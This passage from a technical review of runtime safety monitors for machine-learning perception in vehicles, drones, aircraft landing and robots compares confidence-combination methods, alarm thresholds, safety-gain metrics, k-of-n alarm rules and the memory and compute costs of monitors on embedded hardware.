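The formula shows which confidences to combine, but not how to combine them. If each of the five assumptions in the second bracket holds with probability 0.9 and they are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If murky water causes all the violations, so that they always occur together, the probability is 0.9. If no two violations occur together, it is 0.5. Because the individual confidences are the same in all three cases, Ruchkin and colleagues warn against simply multiplying them.

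*Confidence Composition* compares several ways of combining the confidences of two monitors, using two simulated systems. One system is a weak car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, and the other is an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. For each system, one monitor estimates whether the state is within the verified range, and the other estimates whether the system behaves like its model. The researchers calibrated both monitors on half of the data and tested the combinations on the other half. The table shows how well each method predicted whether the car would reach the top in time or the underwater vehicle would remain safe.

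| Method | Car: ECE | Car: AUC | Vehicle: ECE | Vehicle: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.70 | 0.111 | 0.80 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.67 | 0.239 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.78 | 0.107 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.74 | 0.188 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.76 | 0.079 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.328 | 0.76 | 0.140 | 0.92 |

All the combinations ranked safe and unsafe cases better than either monitor alone. As the researchers expected, the weighted average was less well calibrated than the product. If one assumption has a confidence of 0.9 and the other 0.2, their equally weighted average is 0.55, but the probability that both hold is at most 0.2. Logistic regression and the Bayesian estimate learn from data how the monitors behave together, so developers can no longer build and tune each monitor separately.

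The results for the underwater vehicle show why ranking and calibration need separate tests. The Bayesian estimate had by far the best ranking, so it would suit a monitor with a fixed threshold. But its scores were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for logistic regression. Logistic regression would therefore be better for a system that uses the probability itself.

Ruchkin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the calibration error of the combined confidence. The bound is the sum of three terms: the calibration error with respect to the assumptions, a limit on how often the system stays safe when its behaviour lies outside the model, and a limit on how often it stays safe when an assumption fails. The product had a calibration error of 0.087 with respect to the assumptions, and the simulated car succeeded in 18 per cent of the cases in which an assumption failed.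 The bound is therefore at least about 0.27, roughly twice the measured error of 0.129. It holds, but it is too loose to support a requirement of 1 per cent.

Developers might accept a less accurate confidence measure if it were reliably cautious. Ruchkin and colleagues tried to make theirs more cautious by penalising overconfidence more heavily when they calibrated the two monitors. For the underwater vehicle, the product then no longer overestimated safety in any bin. For the car, its largest overestimate barely changed, from 0.180 to 0.176, while its ECE rose from 0.129 to 0.223. The second monitor had become more cautious on average, but less cautious when its confidence was above 0.9, where a system is most likely to accept a result. The researchers suggest using confidence monitoring as an early warning rather than as the final check on safety.

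## Setting the alarm threshold and counting lost correct detections

Engineers have to choose the limit at which a monitor raises an alarm, whether it computes a brightness value, a distance or a confidence score. A stricter limit loses more correct results. How much this matters depends on what the system does after an alarm, so engineers need to decide on that response before they choose the limit.

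### Veto, second detector and fallback

Suppose a detector reports 95 per cent of pedestrians, and the monitor can veto any report. If the monitor wrongly rejects 4 per cent of the correct reports, the component true positive rate falls to

0.95 · (1 − 0.04) = 0.912.

The braking function now misses 88 out of 1,000 pedestrians instead of 50, because a veto can only remove reports. Interviewee F in the study by Heyn and colleagues attributed this kind of loss to the "second opinion".

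The 4 per cent has to be the false-alarm rate on correct reports of pedestrians. The rate over all correct results can be lower, because most images on a typical drive contain no pedestrian. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the monitor rejected 5 per cent of all correct results but 10 per cent of the correct reports of a pedestrian (18 of 180).

A second detector, such as a radar detector, can have the opposite effect if the system adds its reports to those of the first. The table compares the two arrangements using invented rates, assuming that the detectors make mistakes independently.

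| Arrangement | Pedestrians reported | Empty images with a false report |
|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 95% | 2% |
| Second detector alone | 90% | 3% |
| Both must report (veto) | 85.5% | 0.06% |
| Either may report (addition) | 99.5% | 4.9% |

Adding the second detector's reports increases both true and false reports, so the car misses fewer pedestrians but brakes unnecessarily more often. The gain is smaller if both detectors tend to miss the same pedestrians. If the second detector misses 60 per cent of the pedestrians that the first one misses, the combined detection rate is 97 per cent instead of 99.5 per cent.

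With a fallback, an alarm makes the car slow down while the braking function continues to receive the detector's reports, so the component true positive rate stays at 0.95. A false alarm delays the car. Slowing down also helps when the detector has missed someone.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Counting errors caught, errors accepted and correct results rejected treats all errors as equally serious. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define the three metrics more generally, in terms of what happens after each input. A safety return S(x) adds up scores for how safe the system is in the steps after input x, and a mission return M(x) does the same for its progress. The metrics are averages over all inputs:

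- safety gain = average of S(x) with the monitor minus S(x) without it
- residual hazard = average of S(x) with a perfect ML component minus S(x) with the monitored one
- availability cost = average of M(x) without the monitor minus M(x) with it

Safety gain and residual hazard still add up to the hazard of the unmonitored component. If S is 0 for an accepted error and 1 otherwise, and M is 0 for a rejected correct result and 1 otherwise, the metrics become the same shares of inputs as before. Dividing the safety gain by the component's error rate then gives the monitor detection rate, and dividing the availability cost by the share of correct results gives the monitor false-alarm rate.

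In one test, Guerin and colleagues monitored a small image classifier on pictures with altered lighting. A monitor that used the classifier's internal values had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. The divisions above show that it rejected 23 per cent of the errors and 23 per cent of the correct results, so rejecting images at random would have done as well, even though the safety gain alone looks like a modest benefit.

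They then evaluated a monitor in two ways in a driving simulator. In each of 53 runs of 220 frames, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, with faults such as smoke, sun flare or noise added to the images. The monitor checked image contrast and the consistency of successive bounding boxes, and any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

| What the returns count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
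|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions, and frames in which the car is moving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Measured frame by frame, the monitor caught 76 per cent of the errors and rejected about 9 per cent of the correct results. In the simulated runs, about 15 per cent would have ended in a collision without the monitor. It prevented only half of these collisions and reduced availability by 80 per cent. A single false alarm ended a run, so if false alarms occurred independently in 9 per cent of correct frames, the car would stop after about 11 frames on average. The simulation exaggerates the loss of availability because the car never restarts after a false alarm, but the frame-by-frame figures don't include the effect of an alarm at all.

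A false alarm can also make a system less safe. In the third test, a drone that has lost its position must land in a city. A neural network proposes landing zones, and the monitor re-examines them at higher resolution and rejects any that appear to contain a road or a building. If no zone remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when judged by the zones it rejected, but 0.108 and 0.212 when judged by where the drone landed, because rejecting a good zone may leave only worse ones. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) also found that some monitors scored well on individual metrics but added little to the safety of the whole system.

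The choice of returns is therefore a safety assumption that engineers have to justify. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same three metrics for a driving monitor that should intervene only when a perception error is hazardous.

### OOD detection as a stand-in for error detection

Researchers have tuned many published monitors to recognise OOD inputs instead of the model's errors. Guérin and colleagues argue that this is a poor substitute, partly because nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. They brightened a set of test photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent. People can disagree about whether the first step already counts as OOD, but they can check the classifier's answers against the photographs' labels.

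Even a perfect OOD detector would miss some of the classifier's errors and discard some of its correct results. Suppose a test contains 1,000 ordinary photographs and 1,000 from the first brightening step. At the accuracies above, the classifier is wrong on 63 of the ordinary photographs and 196 of the brightened ones. A detector that rejects all the brightened photographs and no others catches 196 of the 259 errors, or 76 per cent, but also discards 804 of the 1,741 correct results, or 46 per cent.

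Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect detector on their 27 sets of unusual images. The most favourable sets contained only classes that the network had never learned, so rejecting those images could not discard a correct result. Even on these sets, the detector missed more than 7 per cent of the errors in most cases, because the network was wrong on some familiar images too. It missed more when the unusual images were damaged photographs or deliberate attacks.

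Later work supports this. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites recent studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection generally did worse at detecting failures. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that many of these methods also don't properly measure whether an input is OOD, because they treat high uncertainty or a large distance between internal values as equivalent to being OOD.

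The test should still include unusual inputs, since networks make more errors on them. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for evaluating a classifier on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, because it will receive both in use. A safety monitor's test should therefore count the errors caught and the correct results lost across both kinds of input combined.

### The runway experiment

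Dario and colleagues applied the three safety metrics to their runway detector. Earlier sections gave the rejection rates of its monitors, but the metrics also show how much the monitors improve the results that the aircraft uses. The detector's ODD has four conditions:

- The runway has distinctive markings.
- The aircraft is inside the landing cone of exactly one runway.
- The whole runway is visible in the image.
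- The aircraft lands in clear daylight without fog, rain or other adverse weather.

The landing cone is a set of limits on the aircraft's position and attitude. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway along its track, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees to either side. Roll and yaw may each be up to 10 degrees in either direction, and pitch must be between level and 8 degrees nose-down.

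Only 7,868 of the 12,212 synthetic training images (64 per cent) lay inside the cone. The researchers discarded the rest before training so that the detector would learn only from conditions it was meant for. They split the remaining images by runway because pictures of the same runway are too similar to serve as independent checks on each other.

The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small, fast network. Dario and colleagues counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or reported one that was not there. The position monitor ran first and checked the landing cone, followed by the image-property monitor and then the box monitor, which examined the detector's internal values. The table gives the results for the 2,212 undamaged test images. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the error rate among the images that the monitors accepted.

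| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Boxes | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Position and image properties | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| Position and boxes | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
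| Image properties and boxes | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the residual hazard fell by almost half, from 0.202 to 0.105. But the monitors rejected 40.8 per cent of all images to achieve this, and the error rate among the rest was

0.105 / (1 − 0.097 − 0.311) = 0.177.

With the monitors, 17.7 per cent of accepted results were wrong, compared with 20.2 per cent without them. Rejecting the same 40.8 per cent of images at random would have reduced the residual hazard to about 0.120, so most of the improvement came from using fewer results. The aircraft received a correct result for 48.7 per cent of images, down from 79.8 per cent.

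About 38 per cent of the results rejected by the box monitor were errors, compared with about 22 per cent for each of the other two monitors and 20 per cent for random rejection. Adding the image-property monitor to the other two caught more errors but did not make the accepted results more reliable.

The fallback determines whether the residual hazard or the error rate among accepted images matters more. If the aircraft climbs away and tries again after a rejection, every rejected error is a hazard avoided. If the landing system instead waits for the next accepted image, more than one in six of the results it accepts will still be wrong.

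The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Each test image contains one runway, so the detector's reported recall of 0.781 means that it missed the runway in 21.9 per cent of images. Each miss counts as an error, so the error rate should be at least 21.9 per cent, but the published rate is 20.2 per cent. The difference is too small to affect the comparison between the monitors.

For the second experiment, the researchers damaged all 2,212 images in five ways at three levels of severity. The aircraft's recorded position did not change, so they tested only the other two monitors. At the strongest level, the image-property monitor left far less hazard than the box monitor:

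| Damage | Errors without a monitor | Residual hazard: image properties | Residual hazard: boxes | Availability cost: image properties | Availability cost: boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess brightness | 0.605 | 0.000 | 0.401 | 0.395 | 0.098 |
| Defocus blur | 0.616 | 0.000 | 0.486 | 0.384 | 0.154 |
| Fog | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.213 | 0.666 | 0.090 |
| Frosted blur | 0.407 | 0.124 | 0.324 | 0.433 | 0.104 |
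| Gaussian noise | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.184 | 0.085 |

The image-property monitor rejected every image with altered brightness, defocus or noise. This was sensible for noise, because the detector was usually wrong on those images. On the fog images, the detector was right 71 per cent of the time, but the monitor discarded 94 per cent of those correct results. It also rejected almost every image at the mildest level of noise, although the detector was right on 68 per cent of them.

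Dario and colleagues accept such losses because damaged images are rare, but the monitor also discards correct results in normal conditions. If one image in a hundred had the strongest noise, nearly all of the monitor's availability cost, about 0.15, would come from the other 99. Engineers could widen the limits so that the monitor rejects only badly damaged images, but Dario and colleagues did not test this.

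### Choosing a threshold from labelled data

For monitors that compute a score, engineers can look for the threshold in labelled results. They sort the results by score, try each possible cut-off and keep the one that does best on a chosen measure. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, compared two such measures. F1 combines recall (the monitor detection rate) with precision (the share of rejections that are errors), and the g-mean combines recall with specificity (the share of correct results accepted):

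F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

g-mean = √(recall · specificity)

F1 can be highest for a monitor that rejects everything. Suppose the labelled set contains 900 errors and 100 correct results, because the developers filled it with difficult images. Rejecting all 1,000 gives an F1 of 0.95. A monitor that catches 85 per cent of the errors and rejects 5 per cent of the correct results has an F1 of 0.92. Its g-mean is 0.90, compared with 0 for rejecting everything. Dang and colleagues found that the threshold with the best F1 rejected every test image in 116 of their 864 initial experiments. Balancing the numbers of errors and correct results reduced the problem.

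They also tested whether a threshold works on problems nobody anticipated, combining four types of monitor with six image classifiers and nine "threats", such as unfamiliar classes, blur and deliberate attacks. Thresholds worked best when the labelled set included examples of the threat used in the test. Developers often cannot supply such examples, because a safety monitor is meant to catch problems they did not foresee. Without them, using only ordinary images and the g-mean worked better than adding a mixture of other threats. The mixture spread the scores of errors and correct results so widely that the threshold ended up in the wrong place. Published results may therefore be too optimistic if the researchers tuned a monitor on the same threat they tested it with.

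The g-mean gives equal weight to errors caught and correct results kept, which is a drawback for embedded systems. A monitor with 80 per cent recall and 80 per cent specificity has a g-mean of 0.80, while one with 50 per cent recall and 99 per cent specificity has 0.70. The first scores higher even though it would discard a fifth of the correct results. Engineers who know how many correct results the system can lose should fix that limit first, then choose the threshold with the highest detection rate within it. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) reports detectors for industrial plants in this way.

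A stricter limit on false alarms requires more labelled data. With 1,000 correct results, each false alarm adds 0.1 percentage points to the measured rate. A limit of 0.01 per cent allows one false alarm only if there are at least 10,000 correct results. Even if none of 10,000 independent correct results triggers an alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.03 per cent.

### What the area under the curve hides

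Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, which the previous section used to compare how well confidence measures rank results. The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the monitor's detection rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, so it includes performance at false-alarm rates too high for any vehicle.

Two invented monitors show the effect. Monitor A ranks 5 per cent of the correct results as more suspicious than any error, perhaps because raindrops on the lens produce unusual internal values without causing detection errors. It ranks the other 95 per cent as less suspicious than every error, so its AUC is 0.95. Monitor B ranks 60 per cent of the errors as more suspicious than every correct result but cannot distinguish the other 40 per cent from correct results, so its AUC is 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.80.

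| False-alarm rate allowed | Errors caught by A (AUC 0.95) | Errors caught by B (AUC 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 60% |
| 1% | 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 100% | 64% |

Monitor A has the better AUC but catches nothing at the rates a car could accept.

In practice, AUC and the false-alarm rate often favour the same detector. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares OOD detectors for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. For eight of nine types of anomaly, the detector with the best AUC also had the lowest false-alarm rate at a detection rate of 95 per cent. In some of the harder tests, however, a detector could rank normal and abnormal data well and still be slow to cross its alarm threshold. Engineers who can tolerate very few false alarms also need to know the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent or less, which the false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection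 does not show.

### From rates to alarms per hour

A camera that delivers 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If nearly all the results are correct and the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, it raises about 1,080 false flags an hour. In the plant study, a detector that uses every sample makes one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, so under the same assumptions it would raise only about 29 false flags a day.

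| False-alarm rate | Camera at 30 frames a second | One decision every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,400 an hour | 144 a day |
| 1% | 1,080 an hour | 29 a day |
| 0.1% | 108 an hour | 3 a day |
| 0.001% | 1 an hour | 1 a month |

The 5 per cent in the first row follows a common convention in research on monitors, which is to set the threshold so that 95 per cent of correct results pass. A braking function that tracks objects over time may tolerate isolated gaps if each flag removes only one frame's result, but even 0.1 per cent is far too high if each flag makes the car slow down.

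Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, calculated hourly false alarms for surveillance-camera detectors that flag unusual frames by comparing each frame with normal footage. At 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, a threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unusual frames gave a median of 26,406 false alarms an hour when the test footage came from the same dataset as the normal footage. With test footage from a different dataset, the median rose to 32,456 and the average AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.50, no better than chance. The detectors were deliberately simple, so the figures do not represent the best available, but the drop in AUC shows that a threshold measured on one camera may be worthless on another.

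### Rules that require several flagged frames

Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags before triggering the fallback. A k-of-n rule raises the alarm when at least k of the last n frames have flags. If each frame has a flag with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that the rule is satisfied at a given moment is

P = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

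where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j frames out of n. For two of three, there are three ways to have exactly two flags and one way to have three:

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

With p = 0.01, this is 0.000298. For four of six,

P = 15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶,

which is about 0.00000015. The next table multiplies these probabilities by 108,000 frames an hour. The last two columns apply the same formulas to frames on which the detector is wrong, for a monitor that flags 75 per cent of such frames and for one that flags 20 per cent.

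| Rule | False alarms an hour | Errors caught, 75% flagged | Errors caught, 20% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 1,080 | 75% | 20% |
| Two of three | 32 | 84% | 10% |
| Four of six | 0.016 (one in 63 hours) | 83% | 1.7% |

The rule is satisfied at 32 frames, but there are only about 21 separate alarms because two neighbouring flags satisfy it twice in a row. The rules help a monitor that flags most wrong frames, but they make one that flags few of them miss even more errors. The runway box monitor flagged about 20 per cent of wrong images, so under a four-of-six rule it would rarely raise an alarm unless the error lasted for many frames.

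Such a rule also suits a fallback better than a veto. It cannot react to an error that lasts only one frame, and the braking function has already received the first flagged results by the time the alarm comes. The wait adds to the distance the car travels before it reacts.

The calculation, like the martingale in the previous section, assumes independent frames. At 30 frames a second, though, the scene barely changes between frames, so whatever caused a false flag, such as a reflection or a wet patch on the lens, is probably still there in the next frame. Suppose the monitor still flags 1 per cent of the frames, but in bursts of 30 consecutive frames. The 1,080 flags an hour then form 36 bursts, each of which satisfies both rules. The four-of-six rule therefore produces 36 false alarms an hour, more than 2,000 times the predicted 0.016.

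Missed errors come in runs too. If the monitor accepts a frame in which the detector misses a half-hidden pedestrian, it will probably accept the next few as well, so the 84 per cent in the table is also too optimistic. Engineers could compare frames that are further apart, such as one per second, which makes them less alike but delays the alarm. Otherwise they have to count alarms on continuous recordings of normal driving, because bursts don't show up in shuffled test images.

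### How many false alarms a fallback can afford

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculate an upper limit on false alarms for a robot that stops, resets and tries again after each alarm. Stopping a failing attempt early saves time, while a false alarm wastes a reset and a new attempt. The cost of one reset serves as the unit. The break-even false-alarm rate is

f* = p / (1 − p) · d · c · (T − t) / (Δ + C).

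Here p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and c is the cost of one time step. A failed attempt lasts T steps, and the alarm comes after t steps. C is the expected cost of completing a task without a monitor, and Δ is the cost of a reset minus the running time that the false alarm cuts off. On average, the monitor saves money below f* and loses money above it.

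As an invented example, suppose one attempt in ten fails, a failure lasts 220 steps, a success takes 100 steps, and each step costs a thousandth of a reset. A perfect detector recognises every failure at once, so d = 1 and t = 0. If the false alarms also come at the start, Δ = 0.9 and C is about 0.24, which gives

f* = 0.111 · 0.22 / (0.9 + 0.24) = 0.021.

A false-alarm rate above about 2 per cent would cancel the benefit of perfect detection. If only one attempt in a hundred failed, the limit would drop to about 0.2 per cent.

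Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found limits of 2.0 to 3.3 per cent for such an ideal detector in simulated tests of two robot controllers. The controllers were neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. One real monitor, tuned for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, led to 0.08 more resets per completed task than never intervening. The real monitors came out ahead on conventional detection and timing metrics in 61 of 75 comparisons, but no monitor did better than never intervening in any of the 15 cost comparisons.

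The fallback also affected what an alarm could achieve. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 included a point from which the robot would probably have succeeded by carrying on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery movement, but the script made recovery less likely in some other tests.

These limits are based only on time and resets. If each undetected failure also caused damage worth ten resets, the break-even rate in the example above would rise from about 2 to about 50 per cent. For a car that might hit a pedestrian, the acceptable false-alarm rate therefore depends mainly on how engineers weigh a collision against an unnecessary stop, and they cannot determine that weighting from test data.

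## Memory, computation and energy on embedded hardware

A monitor with a well-chosen threshold can still be too large or too slow for the device it runs on. The microcontroller in a small sensor may have 64 KB of working memory, and the processor in a robot may already be busy more than 90 per cent of the time. Interviewee F raised this concern in the study by Heyn and colleagues.

### What to count

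A monitor adds several kinds of cost:

- Stored data: the monitor's parameters, limits or examples, usually in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power.
- Working memory: the RAM that the monitor occupies at its busiest moment, for example to hold intermediate results.
- Operations per input: in a neural network, mostly multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total.
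- Data movement: copying images and internal values between memories, processors or programs.
- Energy: power multiplied by time.
- Signal extraction: computing the values that the monitor checks, such as the average brightness of an image.

Published figures often leave out part of the overhead. *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* (2026) reports timings for a detector on a small ARM microcontroller. It follows MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark for very small devices, which excludes input preparation. Another computer therefore extracted the features, and the microcontroller read them from flash. The energy figure is the running time multiplied by a power of about 75 mW from the chip's datasheet, so a 10 ms calculation would count as 0.75 mJ. Because this estimate depends only on running time, it cannot show, for example, that one method uses more energy because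 it reads memory more often.

The timings in *Lightweight Multi-Scale Anomaly Detection for Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) include copying data to the graphics processor and back. This makes them closer to those of a complete system, but not directly comparable with timings of the calculation alone.

### Cost formulas for one network

Resource use grows differently for each of the main kinds of monitor. Suppose a network distinguishes C classes, has P parameters and needs F multiply-accumulates per image, and the monitor observes a late layer with d values. A range monitor stores b boxes per class, a nearest-neighbour monitor stores n examples, and an ensemble has M networks. An autoencoder has A parameters of its own and needs E operations to compress an image and D for each of its N reconstructions.

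The example network in the table takes a greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels and has 500,000 parameters and 25 million operations per image. The other values are d = 64, C = 10, b = 5, n = 20,000 and M = 5. The autoencoder is as large as the network, with half its operations in the encoder and half in the decoder. Every stored number takes one byte.

| Monitor | Extra stored numbers | Extra operations | Memory in the example | Computation, as a share of the network's |
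|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the confidence score | 1 | About C | 1 byte | Almost 0% |
| Boxes on internal values | 2 · d · b · C | 2 · d · b | 6.4 KB | 0.003% |
| Nearest neighbours, internal values | n · d | n · d | 1.28 MB | 5% |
| Nearest neighbours, raw pixels | n · 9,216 | n · 9,216 | 184 MB | 737% |
| Ensemble of five | (M − 1) · P | (M − 1) · F | 2 MB | 400% |
| Dropout sampling, five runs | 0 | (M − 1) · F | 0 | 400% |
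| Autoencoder, one reconstruction | A | E + D | 500 KB | 100% |
| Autoencoder, ten reconstructions | A | E + 10 · D | 500 KB | 550% |

The formula for boxes has no C in the operations column because the monitor only checks the boxes of the predicted class. The table leaves out working memory, which depends on the order of the calculations. An ensemble can run its networks one after another in the same RAM, but a monitor that compares several layers has to keep the outputs of earlier layers until it needs them.

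Cai and Koutsoukos call nearest-neighbour checks infeasible for real systems because the device has to store the training data. The example supports this for raw pixels. If the device stores the network's internal values instead, they take more than twice as much memory as the network, but they would fit on a board with a few megabytes of flash, and comparing them adds little computation. Developers could also store 2,000 examples instead of 20,000, which would reduce the memory needed to 128 KB, and test how much worse detection becomes.

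The timings that Cai and Koutsoukos report for their simulated emergency brake closely follow the autoencoder formula. On a desktop graphics processor, the network that estimates distance took 3.9 ms per image. The autoencoder monitor took 18.7 ms with five reconstructions, 37.4 ms with ten and 75.2 ms with twenty, or about 3.7 ms per reconstruction. One reconstruction took nearly as long as the monitored network, and twenty took longer than the 50 ms between images. The monitor that maps each image close to a central point needs only one pass and took 2.2 ms, more than half the network's time.

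### Smaller inputs and coarser numbers

Engineers can try to shrink an input monitor that has its own neural network. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, did this for two existing detectors on small robots driving around a model town. One detector uses the compressing half of an autoencoder to recognise rain and unusual brightness. The other recognises rain and snow from optical flow, the apparent movement between successive images. The robots carried either an Nvidia Jetson Nano (a small board with a graphics processor and 2 GB of memory) or a Raspberry Pi 4B with a Coral neural-network accelerator.

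The method first searches for ways to prepare the image that need less computation. The settings it can change include the image size, colour or grey, and the rule for calculating new pixel values when the image shrinks. There are too many combinations to test them all, so a genetic algorithm starts with five, combines the settings of the better ones and occasionally changes a setting at random. Yuhas and colleagues ran separate searches for small, medium and large images so that the results would include some fast detectors.

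Each combination's score is the harmonic mean of its AUC values for the different kinds of unfamiliar image. For two values a and b, this is 2ab / (a + b). With colour images 26 pixels wide, the first detector had an AUC of 0.823 for brightness but only 0.5 for rain, no better than chance. The harmonic mean of these values is 0.62, compared with an ordinary average of 0.66. The lower score makes the search less likely to keep a detector that recognises only one of the two.

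The second step is quantisation, which stores and processes numbers with fewer bits. The table shows the combined AUC scores before and after both steps.

| Detector and input size | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and brightness, 224 × 224 colour (original) | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.836 |
| Rain and brightness, 212 × 212 grey | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| Rain and brightness, 86 × 86 grey | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.834 |
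| Rain and brightness, 29 × 29 grey | 0.802 | 0.812 | 0.817 |
| Optical flow, 120 × 160 (original) | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.979 |
| Optical flow, 96 × 128 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Optical flow, 48 × 64 | 0.942 | 0.929 | 0.904 |

Removing colour and most of the pixels from the input lowered the first detector's score very little. Quantisation slightly improved its smaller versions, and Yuhas and colleagues suggest that this may be because they recalculated the calibration scores for the 8-bit version. The optical-flow detector tolerated the changes less well, and its smallest version lost about a tenth of its score after quantisation to 8 bits.

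Yuhas and colleagues report that response time fell by 37.5 per cent for the first detector, which kept 96.5 per cent of its original AUC, and by 51.2 per cent for the second, which kept 99.3 per cent. These AUC figures match the 29-pixel version with 32-bit numbers and the 96 × 128 version with 8-bit numbers, respectively, so the timings may be for those versions. If they are, the first detector's input shrank from 150,528 values to 841, a factor of 179, while its response time fell by less than half. Much of the remaining time probably goes on steps that don't get faster with smaller images, such as passing data between programs.

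The gains also depended on the board. On the Raspberry Pi's own processor, the original optical-flow detector took 121 ms per image, and the lighter versions cut this by 32.2 to 83.5 per cent, to as little as 20 ms. On the Jetson, however, the full-size optical-flow detector took 6.1 per cent longer with 16-bit numbers and 10.2 per cent longer with 8-bit ones. For the first detector, Yuhas and colleagues attribute a similar slowdown to the time spent converting numbers to 16 bits.

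Yuhas and colleagues had to change the first detector to run it on the Coral accelerator, which didn't support the network's original activation function. That function can output negative numbers, while the replacement outputs only zero or positive ones. The network had been learning the logarithm of a variance, which is often negative, so they retrained it to learn the variance directly. By their measure of how well the network separates factors such as rain and brightness, the new version was better than the original.

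The researchers also tried to save time by splitting the detectors into several programs, so that one could prepare the next image while another processed the current one. This did not increase the number of images processed per second. They think the Jetson had too little memory and kept moving data in and out of swap space, a slower substitute for RAM, but they didn't measure memory use or power. The boards also ran nothing but the detector, so the tests do not show how it would affect another network running on the same board.

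### Sharing one processor with the model

In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, a later study by two of the same researchers, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) ran the monitor and the object detector on one Jetson Nano. They treat total processor time as fixed, so any time the monitor uses comes from the object detector, which then has to work with smaller images or risk finishing too late.

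They compare designs by risk, which is the probability of each hazardous event multiplied by its severity and added up. The car brakes if either the object detector or the monitor signals, so there are two hazards. The car may fail to brake for an obstacle, which has a severity of 3 because it can lead to a head-on collision. It may also brake without an obstacle, which has a severity of 1 because another car may hit it from behind. The risk is

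R = 3 · P(obstacle, no braking) + 1 · P(no obstacle, braking).

Without a monitor, the car fails to brake for an obstacle when the detector misses every obstacle in the image or doesn't finish in time. With a monitor, it fails to brake only if the monitor also raises no alarm or finishes late. Adding a monitor to an unchanged detector can only increase the probability of unnecessary braking, because every alarm on an empty road makes the car brake.

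An invented example illustrates when it is worth giving up some detector accuracy to make room for a monitor. Suppose 40 of 100 images contain an obstacle, and the object detector misses the obstacle in 10 of them and wrongly reports one in 2 of the other 60. Engineers reduce the detector's image size to make room for the monitor, so the detector now misses the obstacle in 14 images. The monitor raises an alarm on 10 per cent of the 58 empty images that the detector judges correctly.

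| Design | Obstacle, no braking | No obstacle, braking | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger detector alone | 10% | 2% | 0.32 |
| Smaller detector, monitor catches 70% of its failures | 4.2% | 7.8% | 0.20 |
| Smaller detector, monitor catches 20% of its failures | 11.2% | 7.8% | 0.41 |

The second design is safer than the first only if the monitor catches at least 42 per cent of the detector's failures. The runway box monitor of Dario and colleagues caught about 20 per cent of errors, and a monitor that weak would increase the risk.

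Yuhas and Easwaran used a small YOLO detector and images of city streets from a driving simulator, with ten levels of artificial rain. They counted images with rain at 10 per cent or less as familiar. The design's average processor load was not allowed to exceed that of the object detector alone. A search program chose the image sizes, the alarm thresholds and one of two types of monitor. It predicted which design to train next from the risks of those it had already tried.

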